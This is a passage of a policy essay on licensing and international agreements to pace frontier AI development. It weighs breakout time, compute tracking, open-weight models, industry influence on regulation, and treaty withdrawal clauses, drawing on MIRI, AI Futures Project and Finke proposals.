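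Governments could abuse these powers, because they would have AI chips gathered in known places and a list of the people able to build advanced AI. Scher and colleagues accept that this carries a risk of authoritarianism but think the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might otherwise control a superintelligence. Their argument depends on superintelligence being likely fairly soon. A reader who expects it in fifty years, or never, has less reason to accept the surveillance.

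Scher and colleagues also raise the problem of latency. Their agreement would let existing chips go on running existing models, so a country that abandoned it could start a large training run quickly. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the shorter breakout time so that people could keep using today's AI, and they rely on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules. Their draft, though very restrictive, therefore leaves a large compute overhang, which they try to make less dangerous by keeping permitted models weak and methods old.

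### Shared data centres and open research

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario of what it thinks governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Plan A would allow far more AI than MIRI's draft, but developers would have much less privacy.

According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two governments would track 98.5% of AI chips through "whitesites", data centres that they audit and monitor. AI would improve rapidly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, governments would pause at models as capable as human geniuses while researchers worked on making AI follow human intentions, and would then deploy millions of such models. The verification technology would take one or two years to develop, and the plan assumes about ten years before people could assemble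 enough untracked computing power.

Research methods would be fully public. The authorities would try to get most improvement from larger training runs and less from better algorithms, because they can monitor data centres but cannot easily stop ideas from spreading. The best argument for this is that it removes much of the guesswork about latency, since each side can see the other's methods and most of its chips, and can use them to estimate how quickly the other could break out.

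If the world had 10 million H100-class chips, an invented round number, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000 chips. Someone who gathered them in one place could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in under five hours and a 10^26 FLOP run in about 19 days. The danger is smaller than these times suggest, because a hidden project would have to overtake developers who had about 66 times as much computing power in tracked data centres and were still improving their models. Under a ban, it would only have to overtake models that had stopped improving.

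In the online discussion of Plan A, one reader argued that limits on data centres would not be enough if researchers could still publish, because someone might find and share a method efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware. The reader wanted legal limits on sharing such discoveries. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter rules if they became politically possible. Another participant pointed out that secrecy would not solve the problem either, because if only Washington and Beijing knew the method, each could use it without the other noticing.

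The disagreement is partly about how likely such a discovery is. If most better methods help mainly in large training runs, as the research on algorithmic progress suggests, publishing them gives little to someone with a few chips, and Plan A looks reasonable. But one exception could defeat the plan, and publication cannot be reversed.

### Whether to tolerate latency

The best reason to tolerate some AI latency is that the same chips, staff and models do useful work. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he expects AI to bring great advances in medicine and to reduce poverty. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up beneficial AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. A government that expected these losses might not sign. The NPT's negotiators accepted nuclear latency for a similar reason.

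Latency could also help enforce a licence. If an unlicensed rival crossed the threshold, licensed developers just below it might catch up within weeks, so the rival would gain less by crossing. But this deters rivals only if governments would let their own developers cross too, and doing so would start the race the licence was supposed to prevent.

A fixed limit could produce a milder race even if everyone obeyed it. Customers want the best model available, so each developer would try to be the first to get as close to the limit as possible, and any that held back would lose business. Before long several companies could be days from crossing, and each would know the others were too. A company that feared a rival was about to cross might decide to cross first. A moving limit would weaken this race, because a developer that got too close could lose its model.

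These arguments apply unevenly to the things a developer accumulates. Chips that serve customers bring large benefits, and inspectors can count them. An unreleased model that does AI research benefits the public much less in the short term and may shorten the breakout time more. It therefore makes sense to tolerate the chips under close monitoring and be much stricter about using the best models to build their successors. A legally required wait of several months would be a start, but 14 days is too short to make much difference.

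### Who writes the terms

The companies with the most AI latency are also writing many of the proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself.

Whether a licence protects the leader depends on its terms. Freezing every company at its present level would lock in the leader's advantage, while a common threshold would let the others catch up. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so newcomers would be exempt until they came close. Anthropic's wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a company that is behind could use its new models at once. Karpf's suspicion is therefore more convincing about who should set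 the terms than about these terms themselves.

Vague terms would also favour the companies. A review by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation was most specific about overriding state laws. The proposal said much less about where to set thresholds, how to measure capability and who would assess it, leaving much of this to policymakers. If a licence had the same gaps, a developer close to the limit could dispute whether it had reached that limit, using measurements that only the developer had.

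Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he says that obeying it should not protect a company from paying for harm it causes through carelessness. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agrees with him on both points. The liability rule would be especially useful for latency. A developer that passed every inspection might still have to pay if it guarded a near-threshold model badly and a thief used a stolen copy to cause harm. That would give it a reason not to keep such models without good cause. But courts award damages after the harm, and no payment could make up for the worst outcomes.

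Politicians may not adopt any of this. Parekh reports that when Amodei first called for slower development in September, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the detailed version has had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Two weeks before the second essay, Leicht had made the similar point that it is much easier to favour slowing down than to defend a particular way of doing it. He also warns that politicians who become alarmed without a plan ready may close a laboratory or ban new models. That gives companies a reason to accept a workable licence early.

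### Unlicensed rivals and open-weight models

A strict licence in one country would restrain only the developers there. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Parekh reports a similar view from Amodei, who says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to 12 months.

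The lead might shrink more slowly than this suggests. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that domestic limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse methods and models to steal. It therefore suggests that the United States could start with rules for its own companies and extend them abroad later, the reverse of the order in Plan A. This argument becomes weaker as Chinese developers make more of their own discoveries and depend less on American work.

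Open-weight models are a harder problem because a licence could forbid its holders to release weights close to the threshold, but it could not withdraw models that others had already released. Anyone with enough chips can start from the best released model. Unless it limits chips, a licence therefore cannot make the world's breakout time longer than it would be starting from that model.

International rules would help with both problems, but the American government has been wary of them. It rejected global governance of AI at a summit in India in February 2026, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). By the time of Amodei's November essay, the government had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The American think tank IFP recommends using talks with China to write joint guidelines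 on rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways to verify them. This falls far short of sharing data centres, but it could save time later, since even Plan A allows a year or two to develop the verification technology.

### Leaving the agreement

An international licence would also need rules for how it ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement that caps the computing power used to train AI, and recommends that it last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions under which governments could safely raise the cap. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

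Finke bases the four months on how quickly an outsider could catch up. Suppose a state that has not signed obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. Members should be free to respond by the time the data centre is ready. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre allows 12 months, but Finke chose four because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Four months is fairly short compared with other treaties, and would fall at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements.

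Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, and the disputes over withdrawals from later treaties, including North Korea's from the NPT. The naval treaty let members leave, but only after about 14 years and with two years' notice. Even without a withdrawal clause, international treaty law allows withdrawal in rare cases when circumstances have changed fundamentally, and Finke thinks the rise of a strong outsider might qualify.

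Four months may be enough to deal with an outsider, but members also need protection from one another. When one of them announces that it is leaving, the others have

time to respond = notice period + breakout time remaining when the notice ends

If the departing state has 10,000 chips and good methods, a 10^24 FLOP training run would add only three days to the four-month notice period. If the agreement had kept every member two years from a dangerous model, and the state could not use the notice period to get closer, the other members would have 28 months. An agreement that tolerates more latency therefore needs a longer notice period.

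A fixed end date creates a similar problem, because everyone knows when it will come. Finke warns that developers who expect the agreement to lapse could spend the time preparing, and that governments might have to tighten the limits to allow for this. If computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, developers would have about 1,000 times as much after five years.

A company cannot withdraw from a law the way a state can leave a treaty, but it could give up its licence or move to a country that does not require one. The regulator could require inspections to continue for any chips and models acquired under the licence, as nuclear suppliers do for the plants they sell. This would work reasonably well for data centres, which are hard to move, but badly for model weights, because the company could have sent a copy abroad before giving up the licence.
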